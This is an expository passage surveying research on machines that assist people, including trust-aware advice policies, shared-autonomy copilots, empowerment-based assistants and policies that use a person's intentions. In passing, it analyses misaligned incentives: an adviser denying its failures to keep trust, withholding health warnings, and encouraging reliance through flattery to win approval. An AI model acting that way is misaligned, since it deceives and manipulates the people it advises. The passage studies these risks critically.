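| Event | Chance that high trust stays high | Chance that low trust becomes high |
|---|---|---|
| Successful delivery | 1 | 0.21 |
| Failure, then a detailed explanation | 0.83 | 0.10 |
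| Failure, then a denial | 0.88 | 0 |

Denials preserve high trust slightly better than explanations do, but never restore it. If one delivery in five fails, these estimates imply that trust is high about 85% of the time when the robot explains its failures and 88% when it denies them. The gap is small and the estimates are uncertain, but a machine trained to maximise trust could learn to deny its mistakes. The designer would have to rule out such denials separately.

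Trust is also hard to observe. *When To Seek Help* (2024) treats it as a hidden state that a robot must infer from people's behavior. In its experiments, a person supervised a robot that collected objects, the reverse of the roles discussed here. Most participants were more likely to step in when their trust was low, especially in difficult tasks. A policy that took trust into account performed better than the best policy that ignored it.

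Asking people how much they trust the advice may also help predict whether they will follow it. *Should I stay or should I show?* (2026) tested a learned policy for deciding when to show people an AI's advice, and found that the trust people reported was broadly consistent with how often they followed the advice.

*Personalized and Trust-Aware Health Recommendation Policies for a Construction Workplace* (Mollabagher, Gautam and colleagues, 2026) models trust as the probability that a worker follows advice. The machine monitors the worker's health and can recommend a break. Taking the break reduces the worker's health loss but takes up working time, and ignoring the recommendation lets the loss grow.

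Trust then rises or falls by a fixed amount that differs between workers. After a recommendation, it rises if the worker's health loss is still above a personal threshold, because the warning seems justified, and falls if the loss is below it. When there is no recommendation, trust moves in the opposite direction in each case.

Mollabagher and colleagues compared a planner that looks two periods ahead with a policy that learned over a long horizon. For workers whose trust changes by large steps, the planner did not recommend breaks, because they would reduce working time with little immediate benefit to health. The learned policy made recommendations to build trust gradually, so that later recommendations would have more effect.

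The workers were simulated, so this result depends on the assumed rule for trust. Under that rule, a worker trusts the machine less after taking a timely break and recovering, because the warning now seems unnecessary. A policy that plans far ahead could therefore learn to hold back its advice until the worker is clearly unwell. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet saw this kind of risk in assuming any particular rule for how adherence changes.

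*Optimizing Digital Therapeutic Interventions* (2026) describes each patient by their level of engagement. Burdensome recommendations and fatigue can lower engagement, and growing confidence can raise it. The program learns how strong these effects are for each patient during treatment, rather than using values fixed in advance. The method still assumes that a single changing quantity is enough to describe a patient's willingness to follow advice.

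Once adherence is part of the state, a machine may also have a reason to increase it that has nothing to do with helping the person. In Oberman's model, ε is the share of behaviour that follows the advice, and it changes after every message:

ε_next = (1 − δ)ε + η(1 − ε)

Here δ is the rate at which reliance fades, and η measures how strongly the message encourages reliance, for example through flattery. If ε is 0.2 and δ is 0.05, a message with η = 0.1 raises ε to 0.27, while one with η = 0 lets it fall to 0.19.

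Oberman considers an adviser that receives a reward for approval in each round. Encouraging reliance then means giving up some reward early to gain more later, which is worthwhile only if the relationship lasts long enough. In one worked example, the adviser's best policy never encourages reliance in 15-round sessions but does in 16-round sessions. A test that used only the 15-round sessions would miss the problem.

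Grand-Clément and Pauphilet show that higher adherence never hurts when the machine maximises the same reward as the person. Oberman doesn't assume a shared reward, and proves that higher adherence can never improve the result a person can guarantee whatever the adviser says. The proof requires that the adviser can recommend anything the person could do, and that the person's fallback doesn't depend on the advice. In the model, a fixed cap on ε limits how much of that guarantee the person can lose, and resetting the adviser's memory often enough removes its incentive to encourage reliance.

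## Helping without knowing the person's goal

In most of the methods so far, the machine is given a definition of a good outcome and has to learn how the person will behave. In shared autonomy, the pilot often has a goal that the copilot can't observe. Reddy and colleagues give the example of a drone pilot tracking a herd of animals who decides to focus on one that looks injured. A designer could hardly list every such goal in advance, and the copilot receives only sensor readings and the pilot's commands.

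A command is therefore both an instruction and evidence of the pilot's goal. If the pilot steers left, the target may be on the left, or the pilot may have pressed the wrong key. The copilot has to correct enough to prevent a crash, but not so much that it steers the pilot away from the target.

### Staying close to the command

Reddy and colleagues (2018) add the pilot's current command to the copilot's state and split the reward into two parts. The designer writes the part that applies to any goal, such as a penalty for speed and tilt. The other part depends on the goal, and the copilot receives it only as a signal, for example when the pilot presses a button to report success. Over many flights, the copilot learns which actions tend to succeed after which commands, without needing an explicit list of goals.

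The copilot discards the actions whose values are too low and picks the remaining one closest to the person's command. It doesn't simply take the highest-value action because people steer by watching what their commands do. If the craft doesn't respond to their commands, those commands get worse and reveal less about the goal.

Suppose four actions have values of −10, 0, 6 and 10, and the person chooses the one with value 0. The rule subtracts the lowest value from each, giving 0, 10, 16 and 20, and keeps the actions with at least (1 − α) times the highest. With α = 0.6 the cut-off is 8, so the person's command, now at 10, goes through unchanged. With α = 0.3 the cut-off is 14, and the copilot replaces the command with whichever of the two best actions resembles it more. In Lunar Lander, an action consists of a steering direction and a main engine setting, and resemblance is the number of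 these that match.

The copilot landed at the right site 2.6% of the time without a pilot, and the simulated laggy pilot did so 15% of the time without a copilot. Together they succeeded 28.7% of the time. The 12 human players also succeeded significantly more often, and crashed less, with a copilot than without one. The teams succeeded more often than the copilot flying alone, but they also crashed more.

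Reddy and colleagues then had four people land a real drone on a pad while pointing its camera at a particular object, such as a red chair. The copilot knew where the pad was but not which object the pilot had to film. The teams did significantly better than the pilots or the copilot alone, although four people is a very small sample. In this test α was 1 whenever the pilot pressed a key, so the drone followed every command, and 0 when the pilot pressed nothing. In effect, the two took turns, and the pilot decided when to hand over control.

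The right α depends on the pilot, so the designer has to tune it. It was 0 for the simulated pilot that ignored gravity and about 0.5 for the laggy and noisy ones.

If the designer knows the possible goals and how the pilot behaves when pursuing each one, the copilot can use Bayes' rule to infer the goal from the pilot's commands. With the laggy pilot, this inference worked better than adding the raw command to the state. It can fail badly when the list of goals is wrong, as a later example shows.

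### Overriding only when every goal agrees

*Shared Autonomy with IDA* (McMahan, Peng and colleagues, 2024) presents Interventional Diffusion Assistance, a method that uses a set of possible goals without guessing which one is real. It replaces the person's command only if the copilot's alternative is better for every goal in the set.

They first train an expert program in a simulator where it can see the goal. This training also produces the expert's Q-function, Q^{π_e}(s, a | g), which gives the expected total reward for taking action a in state s and then following the expert, when the goal is g.

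The expert then performs the task to produce 10 million pairs of states and actions. McMahan and colleagues delete the goals from these records and use the remaining data to train a diffusion model, a network that learns to remove random noise. The copilot adds some noise to the pilot's command and uses the model to remove it, which produces a command similar to the pilot's but closer to what the expert would give. Adding more noise corrects more of the pilot's mistakes but preserves less of the pilot's intention.

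Most diffusion copilots execute the cleaned-up command at every step. Here, a gate compares it with the original. For each possible goal, it records +1 if the copilot's command, a_c, has the higher expert value and −1 if the pilot's command, a_p, does. It then averages over the set of goals, G:

A = (1/|G|) Σ_g sign[Q^{π_e}(s, a_c | g) − Q^{π_e}(s, a_p | g)]

The copilot overrides the pilot only when A = 1. Suppose there are three possible landing pads and the values are as follows:

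| Situation | Whose command | Left pad | Centre pad | Right pad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Craft tipping over | Pilot's | 20 | 25 | 30 |
| Craft tipping over | Copilot's | 60 | 70 | 65 |
| Craft level | Pilot's | 40 | 55 | 80 |
| Craft level | Copilot's | 60 | 75 | 70 |

When the craft is tipping over, the copilot's command is better for all three pads, so A is 1 and the copilot overrides. When the craft is level, A is (1 + 1 − 1)/3, or 1/3, and the pilot's command goes through. A gate that compared average values would have overridden the pilot here, since the copilot's command averages 68 and the pilot's 58. A pilot heading for the right pad would then have lost 10 points.

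Because of this caution, the copilot does not help a pilot who wants the centre pad and has steered badly. It would not override the pilot's command even if that command were worth 0 for both the left and centre pads, because a single unlikely goal is enough to block an override. McMahan and colleagues suggest that future versions could give likely goals more weight or leave out unlikely ones.

### What the theorem covers

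McMahan and colleagues prove a theorem about J, the expected total reward when rewards count for less the later they come. Let π_p be the pilot's policy, π_c the copilot's, and π_I the combination of the two under the gate. The theorem has two parts:

- If the pilot's commands are near-optimal, J(π_I) ≥ J(π_p).
- If the pilot's commands are close to the worst available, J(π_I) ≥ J(π_c).

It does not cover pilots in between, who include most of the people such a system would help. McMahan and colleagues still cite it when they conclude that the method does not degrade human performance.

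Their appendix has a bound for any pilot:

J(π_I) ≥ J(π_p) − βR[γ/(1 − γ)]²D

Here β is a weighted rate of intervention, R is the range of the reward at each step, γ is the weight on each later step relative to the one before, and D, which ranges from 0 to 2, measures how much the two policies differ. With β = 0.1, R = 1, γ = 0.99 and D = 1, the bound allows a loss of 980. Total reward can vary by only 100 in such a problem, so the bound excludes no possible loss.

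The proof of the second part also wrongly assumes that whenever the copilot stays silent, the pilot's command is at least as good for every goal. In the example with the level craft, the copilot stays silent even though its own command is better for two of the three pads. The conclusion still holds for a pilot whose commands are terrible for every goal, because the copilot then overrides almost all of them. But a pilot who flies skilfully to the wrong pad also does badly at the real task, and the copilot would hardly ever override that pilot.

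### A test with eight people

Eight people who had never played Lunar Lander each flew 90 times alone, 90 times with a diffusion copilot that adjusted every command, and 90 times with the gate. They did not know which version they were using.

| Control | Landed on target | Crashed | Ran out of time | Landed elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 14.0% | 85.8% | 0.0% | 0.2% |
| Constant copilot | 68.2% | 3.6% | 13.8% | 14.4% |
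| Selective intervention | 91.7% | 8.2% | 0.1% | 0.0% |

The constant copilot kept the craft safe but often prevented people from finishing or made them land in the wrong place. Selective intervention almost eliminated both problems, but crashes were more than twice as common as with the constant copilot. If only landings on target and crashes matter, selective intervention is better unless a crash is more than about five times as bad as a landing on target is good, which may be the case for a real aircraft.

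Participants also rated selective intervention as easier than the constant copilot and felt more in control with it. McMahan and colleagues list the three conditions in the same order as the table. If everyone flew them in that order, practice may have slightly improved performance in the last condition, although each person went through the sequence three times.

In simulation, the gate also outperformed the intervention penalties of Tan and colleagues. With a copilot built on the same kind of network, the gate raised the noisy pilot's success rate to 83%, compared with 58% for the penalty, and the laggy pilot's to 96%, compared with 76%.

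The set of goals need not be exact. In a task where a robot arm reaches for targets, a noisy pilot hit 1.6 targets per minute alone and 3.3 with the gate. When the gate used made-up goals near the arm instead of the real range of targets, the pilot still hit 2.9. A skilled pilot's rate fell from 18.8 to 18.0 with the made-up goals, though the drop could be due to chance.

### When the expert won't be carrying on

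The gate compares commands as though the expert program would fly the rest of the way, even though the person will be flying. It therefore uses the optimal-play value from the chess examples, with an expert program in place of perfect play.

As in the decision tree, an override can therefore start a plan that the person can't finish. If a pilot who tends to brake late chooses a slow descent, the gate will replace it with a fast one whenever an expert would do better with the fast descent, whichever pad the pilot is aiming for.

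This assumption probably does little harm in Lunar Lander, because the copilot gets another chance to act at the next frame. Failing to brake is bad whichever pad the pilot wants, so the copilot can brake and finish the plan it started. The assumption matters more when the remaining steps depend on the goal, because different goals call for different actions and the copilot will leave the pilot to fly without help. It also matters when the copilot has few interventions left or can only give advice.

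Using the human value function would avoid this error, but it would require a model of each pilot. McMahan and colleagues trained their gate once and used it with all eight people.

### Small corrections learned in simulation

Needing an expert is a serious limitation for tasks that no program can yet do reliably. Sha, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient and Reliable Teleoperation through Real-to-Sim-to-Real Shared Autonomy*, point out that once a good autonomous program exists, the difficulty of remote control may no longer be the main problem. They instead train a residual copilot, which adds a limited correction to each of the person's commands, as Schaff and Walter did mainly in simulation. The copilot learns by trial and error in a simulator and then helps people control a real robot arm.

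Sha and colleagues build the simulator's stand-in for the person from less than five minutes of recorded remote control. At each point, the stand-in finds the recorded commands closest to the arm's current position, rotation and grip, picks one at random, favouring the nearest, and replays the next few commands from that recording. Small random disturbances give the copilot practice in situations the recordings don't cover.

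Training with replayed recordings worked much better than training with a cloned pilot. On the hardest simulated task, threading a nut onto a bolt, Sha and colleagues scored progress from 0 to 1 and tested each copilot with five simulated pilots. The copilot trained with a clone scored at most 0.02 with any of them. The copilot trained with recordings scored between 0.21 and 0.81, and improved on all five pilots' unaided results. Schaff and Walter's method had worked even with very poor clones, but here the copilot got its main reward only for completing the task. Sha and colleagues think that a copilot training with the clone rarely got close enough to success to learn.

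The corrections did not always help good pilots. When inserting a peg, the simulated expert's progress fell from 0.99 to 0.93.

Twelve novices used the real arm to mesh gears or insert pegs, and four experienced operators used it to thread nuts, with clearances below a millimetre. The copilot raised success rates on all three tasks, by up to 30% for nut threading, and people reported less effort. But they knew when they had help, which may have influenced their ratings.

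The copilot does not infer the person's goal, but it had little to infer because Sha and colleagues trained it separately for each task, with a reward for completing that task, and it could observe where the parts were. In the peg task, the main choice left to the person was when to close the gripper. The study shows that a copilot can handle the delicate part of a known task, but not that it can help someone whose goal is unknown.

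### Blending with a pretrained robot model

General-purpose robot models offer another source of assistance. These programs turn camera images and a written instruction into movements, but often fail when objects are in unfamiliar places or the instruction changes. Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *SAPS*, combine such a model with a person's joystick commands without retraining it:

a = α a_model + (1 − α) a_human

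When the person gives no command, α is 1 and the model fully controls the arm's movement. The person decides when to step in, so the system needs neither a value function nor a list of goals. This is closer to a person supervising a robot than to a machine advising or correcting a person.

Zhou and colleagues compared three ways to set α when the person does give a command. Takeover sets it to 0, and equal blending to 0.5. The third method uses the angle θ between the two movements:

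α = 1 / (1 + e^{−6 cos θ})

If the movements point the same way, α is about 0.998 and the model has almost complete control. If they are at right angles, α is 0.5. If they point in opposite directions, α is about 0.002 and the person has almost complete control.

Fourteen people tested the methods in simulation, and 13 of them also used a real arm:

| Control | Success in simulation | Success with the real arm | Time the person gave commands, real arm |
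|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 8.3% | 8.3% | 0% |
| Person alone | 44.0% | 34.5% | 100% |
| Equal blending | 44.0% | 64.3% | 45% |
| Takeover | 65.5% | 77.4% | 44% |
| Blending by angle | 75.0% | 67.2% | 43% |

With the real arm, all three methods significantly improved on the person working alone, but in simulation only blending by angle did. Equal blending probably failed in simulation because one task required people to push against the model for a long time, and equal and opposite movements cancel out.

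Blending by angle has a similar weakness when the model and the person partly disagree. If the model steers left around an obstacle and the person steers right, a mixture of the two good routes may lead straight into it. The gate of McMahan and colleagues avoids this by executing one command or the other.

Users may prefer direct control even when help improves their results. Zhou and colleagues also tested the system with a man with quadriplegia who had a lot of experience controlling robots. With the real arm, blending reduced his task times by 15.5% and left his success rate unchanged, but he found it more work than direct control. He ranked direct control first both in simulation and with the real arm. He had no training with the blended methods, so his preference might change with practice.

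### Giving the person more options

Another approach makes no attempt to work out the goal. The machine tries to increase the person's empowerment, a measure of how much their actions can affect what happens next. Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE*, define it for a state s as

E(s) = max I(A; S_T | s)

where A is a sequence of the person's actions and S_T is the state it leads to after T steps. The mutual information, I, measures how much knowing the actions tells us about the resulting state, and the maximum is over all the ways the person might choose them. If every sequence has a certain outcome, E(s) is the logarithm of the number of different states the person can reach. Someone trapped in one square has log₂ 1 = 0 bits of empowerment. If the machine moves a block so that they can reach four squares, they have 2 bits.

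The machine gives the person more options without choosing a goal for them. A new option helps only if the person can use it and it lets them reach an outcome they couldn't reach before.

Du and colleagues compared maximising empowerment with goal inference on a simulated grid, where four blocks surrounded a person who couldn't move them. When the machine had two possible goals to choose from and one was correct, goal inference always succeeded, in 2.6 steps on average. When the real goal wasn't on the machine's list, goal inference succeeded only 55% of the time. In the failures, the machine put a block on the real goal, the person waited next to it, and the machine learned nothing more. Maximising empowerment always succeeded but took 4.8 steps, because it helped with every destination at once.

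They also tested a simpler version with 20 people playing Lunar Lander. From each state, the program simulated ten random flights and gave the copilot a bonus for a wide spread of final positions. People landed successfully 33% of the time with this copilot and 17% with one trained without the bonus. The copilot trained with the bonus steadied the craft, which made it easier to steer. Both copilots also received a reward for landing at the right site, so the study tested empowerment only as an addition to that reward. The success rates aren't comparable with those of McMahan and colleagues, who used a different version of the game.

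When Du and colleagues made the bonus too large, the copilot hovered and prevented people from landing, because a craft in the air can still go to many more places than a landed one. Reaching almost any goal closes off some options, so a machine that values only options can oppose the person just as they are about to succeed. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) gives the example of a couple whose decision to have a child leaves them fewer choices of holiday. An assistant should not discourage them for that reason.

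That paper uses *effective empowerment*, which measures the influence of the actions a person tends to take and is easier to estimate in complex settings. In a simulated kitchen with a cramped layout, an assistant trained this way helped a cloned human policy earn 91 points, compared with 69 for a random assistant and 39 for one that inferred the reward. The paper also proves that high effective empowerment guarantees a certain average reward over a long enough horizon. The proof assumes that people's goals are spread evenly over all possible states, so the guarantee doesn't cover an individual with a particular goal.

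Effective empowerment has a lower ceiling for predictable people, because an action can't reveal more about the future than the uncertainty in the action itself. The limit is 0.47 bits for the attentive driver, who brakes nine times out of ten, and 0.97 bits for the distracted driver. Maximising effective empowerment could therefore lead a machine to steer people towards situations in which they are undecided.

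A coding assistant can be useful without knowing the programmer's goal. In *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025) trained an assistant to write the predictable parts of a program and stop where the programmer has a real choice. They used a language model to estimate how likely each continuation was in programs that people had written. The assistant learned to suggest the longest stretch whose combined probability stayed above a threshold. If successive pieces have probabilities of 0.95, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3, and the threshold is 0.5, the suggestion ends after the third piece, because the fourth would lower the combined probability from 0.77 to 0.23.

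In a study with 18 programmers, 78% preferred this assistant to the alternative. The programmers accepted its suggestions 31% more often and later deleted 26% less of the text they had accepted. The study suggests that an assistant can be more useful if it stops before the decisions it can't make for the user. However, the training used existing programs and no reinforcement learning, and predictability is only a rough substitute for empowerment.

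Giving one person more options can leave another with fewer. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) simulated grids in which an assistant moved boxes to empower its user while a second person, the bystander, pursued their own goals. Moving a box out of the user's way could block the bystander. The bystander had less empowerment than with a reference assistant in 27% to 96% of the grids, depending on the assistant's objective and abilities.

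## Using what the person knows and the machine does not

A machine may be unable to observe facts that a person knows, as well as the person's goal. The car parts merchants who overrode their software had heard from suppliers how new products were selling, information the software did not have. A doctor may notice that a patient looks frightened and never write it down. When a hidden fact influences both a person's decision and its outcome, statisticians call it an *unobserved confounder*. It makes records of past decisions misleading, but the person's choice can also give the machine information that is missing from its data.

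### A doctor who is always wrong

Suppose a hidden coin decides which of two treatments will succeed. A doctor sees a sign that shows how the coin landed but reads it backwards, and so always intends the treatment that will fail. If a success scores 1 and a failure 0, the results are:

| Coin | Treatment that works | Doctor intends | Doctor alone | Machine that always picks A | Machine that reverses the doctor |
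|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | A | B | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Tails | B | A | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Average | | | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |

A machine that can't observe the coin will never average more than 0.5, however much data it has, but it will always succeed if it is told what the doctor intends and does the opposite. If the doctor intends the right treatment with probability q whichever way the coin lands, the machine can score q by following the doctor or 1 − q by doing the opposite. A doctor who is right 10% of the time is therefore as useful to the machine as one who is right 90% of the time, and one who is right half the time doesn't help it.

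The doctor's records show that both treatments always fail. A trial that assigned treatments at random would find that each works half the time. Together, these results show that the machine should reverse the doctor's choice, though neither is enough alone. Treatment A works for half of all patients but fails for the half the doctor meant to give it to, so it must work for the other half. With three or more treatments, this subtraction generally can't determine how well each treatment works for each group of patients the doctor meant to treat differently.

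*An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee, 2026) gives a similar example in which the people don't know what is influencing them. A casino has two slot machines. The machine that gamblers feel like playing depends on whether they are drunk and whether a machine is blinking, and the casino makes that machine pay out less often. Gamblers who follow their instinct win 15% of the time. Inspectors who send players to machines at random find a win rate of 30%, the legal minimum. Gamblers who went against their instinct would win 45% of the time, but standard learning algorithms never find this strategy because they don't use the gambler's intended choice as an input.

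### Why a person can stay useful after training

Zhang and Bareinboim (2022) argue in *Can Humans Be out of the Loop?* that a machine can still need people after it understands its environment. For example, it may know exactly how mood affects a patient's response to a drug but not know the mood of today's patient. Much of the research on learning from people instead treats them as teachers whom the machine no longer needs once it has that understanding.

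In the main example, a physician decides at each visit whether to give a patient a drug. The decision depends on the patient's corticosteroid level, mood and finances, but for privacy reasons the machine has access only to the corticosteroid level. The physician's decisions leave the patient healthy after a visit with probability 0.25 if the level was low and 0.15 if it was high, while the opposite decisions would raise these probabilities to 0.85 and 0.75.

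A machine that ignores the physician gets 0.55 and 0.45 whether or not it gives the drug, so all it can do is try to keep the patient's corticosteroid level low. Zhang and Bareinboim compared the total reward of several policies, including some with a cap on how often the machine could use the physician's intention:

| Who decides | Total reward |
|---|---|
| Physician | 4,649 |
| Random choice | 12,147 |
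| Machine without the physician's intention | 12,162 |
| Machine that can use it up to 10% of the time | 13,023 |
| Machine that can use it up to 50% of the time | 15,580 |
| Machine that can use it up to 90% of the time | 18,736 |
| Machine that always uses it | 19,650 |

The reward rises almost in proportion to the cap because knowing the intention helps about equally at every visit. If it helped much more at some corticosteroid levels than at others, the machine could earn more reward under a small cap by asking only at those levels.

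In this example, doing the opposite of what the physician intends gives the better treatment in every case, so it works as well as knowing the patient's mood and finances directly. It also undermines the patient's privacy, because a machine that knows the physician's rule and the corticosteroid level can work out from the intention whether mood and finances are both good or both bad, or whether one is good and the other bad.

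### When the person adds nothing

Zhang and Bareinboim prove that the best policy that uses the person's intention is never worse than the best one that doesn't, because the machine can ignore the intention. They also prove that the two are equally good if the person reacts only to things the machine observes too, because the intention then adds no information about the situation.

The person also adds nothing by reacting to facts that are hidden from the machine but don't affect the outcome. A doctor who prefers whichever drug has the nicer packaging may be hard to predict, but that preference doesn't help determine which drug will work.

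These results compare the best possible policies, so a machine that has learned imperfectly may still benefit from the judgement of someone who has no extra information. The results also leave out other reasons to involve people, such as keeping someone responsible for the decision.

### Learning what an intention reveals

A machine can use a person's intentions by adding the intended action to its state, much as the copilots in shared autonomy do with the pilot's command. It then has to learn how each action turns out after each intention. Zhang and Bareinboim describe a way to collect the data in *Human-Assisted Agent for Sequential Decision-Making*. The machine records the state and the intended action, blocks that action, takes a random one instead and records the result.

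With real patients, this would mean overruling doctors at random, which would often be unacceptable. Ordinary records can replace part of the experiment because they already show what happens when the person does what they intended. In the 2022 simulations, a program that started with 5,000 such records settled on a good policy after 2 episodes, while one that started with none took 25.

Adding only the current intention works if the hidden facts are new at each step. The physician example assumes this by drawing the patient's mood and finances afresh for every visit. Real patients' finances change slowly, so earlier intentions would also contain useful information. The machine would then need to keep a running estimate of the hidden facts, which makes the problem much harder to solve.

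The method also relies on the person continuing to decide the same way. If the doctor in the coin example learns to read the sign correctly and the machine keeps reversing every decision, the score falls from 1 to 0.

### Super reinforcement learning

Wang, Shi and Qi (2026), in *Blessing from Human-AI Interaction*, use the term "super reinforcement learning" for methods that make the person's action an input to the machine's policy. For a single decision, their *super-policy* is

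ν\*(s, a′) = argmax_a E[R(a) | S = s, A = a′]

Here a′ is the action the person recommends in state s, and R(a) is the reward that action a would bring. The policy picks the action with the highest average reward across cases where the person would recommend a′.

The super-policy is always at least as good as the person alone and as the best policy that doesn't use the person's recommendation, a′. This is because the super-policy is the best of all policies that take a′ as an input, including those that always copy a′ and those that always ignore it. The guarantee also holds for sequences of decisions, where the policy can use all the person's recommendations so far as well as the actions taken.

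Wang and colleagues illustrate this with a small example in which a hidden fact has two possible values and the person tries to match it. Their formulas give these average rewards:

| Chance that the person's action fails to match | Person alone | Best policy without the person | Super-policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1.0 |
| 0.2 | 0.36 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| 0.4 | 0.12 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
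| 1 | −0.6 | 0.4 | 1.0 |

As in the coin example, a person who always fails to match is as useful as one who never fails. When the chance of failure is 0.4, the person's action still gives some information about the hidden fact, but not enough to change the best decision. Wang and colleagues prove that, with two actions, the super-policy improves on the best ordinary policy only if, in some situations, the best action depends on what the person chose.

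They aim to learn the super-policy from existing records, without experiments. These records never show what would have happened if the person had intended one action but someone had taken another. Their method estimates these missing outcomes using two *proxies*, recorded variables related to the hidden fact. One may be related to the person's action but must not affect the reward directly, and the other may be related to the reward but must not depend on the action. If these and some further assumptions hold, the proxies contain enough information for the estimate. The data can't fully confirm the assumptions, because they concern a fact that nobody recorded.

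In simulations where the assumptions held, the learned super-policy's total reward over ten steps was 0.70 below the best possible, while that of a policy that ignored the recorded person's actions was 1.73 below. Over twenty steps, the gaps were 3.54 and 5.68.

Wang and colleagues also applied the method to 13,011 patients whom UK hospitals had assessed for intensive care. The person's action was the doctor's recommendation on whether to admit the patient, and the reward was 100 if the patient survived for seven days. The two proxies were a standard early-warning score and whether the patient was close to cardiac arrest.

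The super-policy had an estimated value of 88.70, compared with 88.18 for a policy based only on the patient's basic data and the number of free beds. The difference is about one extra survivor per 200 patients. It could be due to chance, because it is less than twice the standard error of either estimate. The estimates also depend on the same proxies as the policies, so poorly chosen proxies could make both the estimates and the policies wrong.

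The same mathematics applies when the roles are reversed and a person makes the final decision after receiving a machine's recommendation. A person who made the best possible use of the recommendation would do at least as well as either party alone. Real people may not manage this, because they would have to know when the recommendation reveals something they have missed.

### Narrowing the options

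A super-policy that learns from a doctor makes the final decision and may overrule the doctor's advice. Straitouri and colleagues reverse this order. Their system first removes some of the possible actions, and the person then chooses from the rest, called the *action set*. The person can use private knowledge in choosing, and the machine doesn't have to learn what the choice reveals.

To build the set, the system takes an AI program's score for each action and rescales the scores so that the worst action has 0 and the best has 1. If q̃(a) is the rescaled score of action a, the set contains the best action and every other action for which

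q̃(a) + W ≥ 1 − ε

As before, ε sets how far an action's score may fall below the best, from almost no choice at 0 to a free choice at 1. W is a small random boost that the system redraws at each step and adds to every score except the best. It is the absolute value of a normally distributed number with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. In the study, σ was 0.01.

The boost prevents small changes in ε from causing sudden jumps in the chance that the person can choose an action. Suppose the second-best action has a score of 0.93. Without the boost, the person can never choose it at ε = 0.069 and always can at ε = 0.07. With the boost, the chance that the set includes it is about 5% at ε = 0.05, 32% at 0.06 and 100% at 0.07.

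Straitouri and colleagues prove that a small change in ε changes the probabilities of the possible sets by a total of at most about 1.6/σ times that change, however many actions there are. They assume that people choose in the same way whenever they face the same situation and the same set, so a small change in ε has only a limited effect on what people do and on their expected total reward.

The proof also gives a maximum slope for the reward as a function of ε:

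1.6 r_max / (σ(1 − γ)²)

Here r_max is the largest possible reward or penalty at one step, and γ is again the weight on later steps. With σ = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, as in the study, the maximum slope is 1.6 million times r_max. A curve that steep could rise and fall many times between neighbouring settings, so the theorem rules out jumps but gives little information about how smooth the curve is in practice. Straitouri and colleagues assumed a slope of 150 when they tested their method for tuning ε.

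That method is a *bandit algorithm*, a program that repeatedly tries options with unknown average rewards to find the best one. Here each option is a value of ε, and each try is one game. The algorithm splits the range from 0 to 1 in half and tests the midpoint of each half. If a midpoint does so badly that no value in its interval could be the best, given the assumed slope, the algorithm discards that interval. It then halves the remaining intervals and tests each new midpoint with more games, so it plays most of its games near the best value. In tests based on recorded games, the algorithm found better values than spreading the same number of games evenly over the range did.

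### The wildfire game

The recorded games came from the firefighting study with 1,600 people. Each person played ten games, 16,000 in total, with about 400 for each value of ε. The forest was a grid of 100 tiles, and fire spread more easily to tiles with more trees. The AI had trained on 150,000 simulated games.

People did best with ε between about 0.08 and 0.12. Their average reward was then about 30% better than that of people without help and 2% better than the AI's, and both differences were statistically significant. The reward is minus the number of tiles that catch fire, so the 30% gain appears to mean that about 30% fewer tiles burned, not that 30% more survived. Straitouri and colleagues identified the best range from the same games used to measure these gains, which may slightly exaggerate the small advantage over the AI.

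The players had no private knowledge in this game, because the AI received the full state of the forest. By Zhang and Bareinboim's theorem, people could therefore add nothing to an AI that played perfectly. The advantage over the AI must come from its mistakes. When it gave several tiles similar scores, people often chose a better tile than the one it scored highest. This result is useful for an imperfect AI, but it doesn't show how well action sets work when people know something the AI doesn't. It also comes from a single game, so it doesn't establish whether teams generally beat their best member.

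### When the right action is outside the set

Private knowledge doesn't help if the set leaves out the action it supports. Suppose the hidden coin is slightly biased, so that treatment A works 60% of the time and B 40%, and the doctor now reads the sign correctly. Alone, the doctor always succeeds. The AI can't observe the coin and scores the treatments 0.6 and 0.4, which become 1 and 0 after rescaling. With ε = 0.1, the set contains only A, and the doctor's success rate falls to 60%. A machine that used the doctor's intention as an input would learn to follow it and succeed every time.

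The rescaling adds to this problem because it stretches any gap between two treatments to the full range from 0 to 1. An AI that rates A slightly above B therefore excludes B just as firmly as one that rates A far above B.

If the doctor knows better in most cases, tuning ε will fix the problem, because wider sets of options will earn more reward and the algorithm will raise ε. But tuning may not protect knowledge that matters only rarely. Suppose narrowing the options gains 1 point in 99 decisions out of 100 and loses 50 points in the other, by blocking an action that only the person knows is right. Narrowing still gains a net 49 points per 100 decisions, so the algorithm will choose it and block the person when their knowledge is most valuable. Straitouri and colleagues suggest letting ε vary with the state, but this helps only if the machine can recognise the states in which the person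 knows more.

They also say that systems for high-stakes decisions should account for safety, because their method considers only average reward. One safeguard would be to let the person choose an excluded action after an extra step, such as giving a reason. This would fit better with the EU rule that people overseeing high-risk systems must be able to disregard or override the output. However, it would turn the restriction into strong advice, and people would again have to judge when to trust the machine, which the action set was meant to make unnecessary.

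Fixed restrictions also prevent the doctor from ever choosing a treatment the AI excludes, so the records will never show when the doctor would have been right. A designer could ask for the doctor's intended treatment before showing the allowed treatments, and sometimes permit the doctor's choice even if the AI would have excluded it. Comparing the results would show whether the doctor's disagreements with the AI reflect information that the AI lacks.

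## How assistance changes the person

Suppose a person makes an error in 10% of critical states and a machine catches 80% of those errors, so that errors remain in 2% of those states. If the person comes to rely on the machine and their own error rate rises to 30%, errors remain in 6%. If it rises above 50%, errors remain in more than 10%, and the pair does worse than the person originally did alone. If the machine then fails, all of the person's errors go uncaught, at the higher rate.

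A test run after the person's unaided error rate has risen from 10% to 30% could make the machine look better than it is. Switching the machine on would then cut the error rate to 6%, an apparent gain of 24 percentage points, but the gain over the person's original rate is only 4 points.

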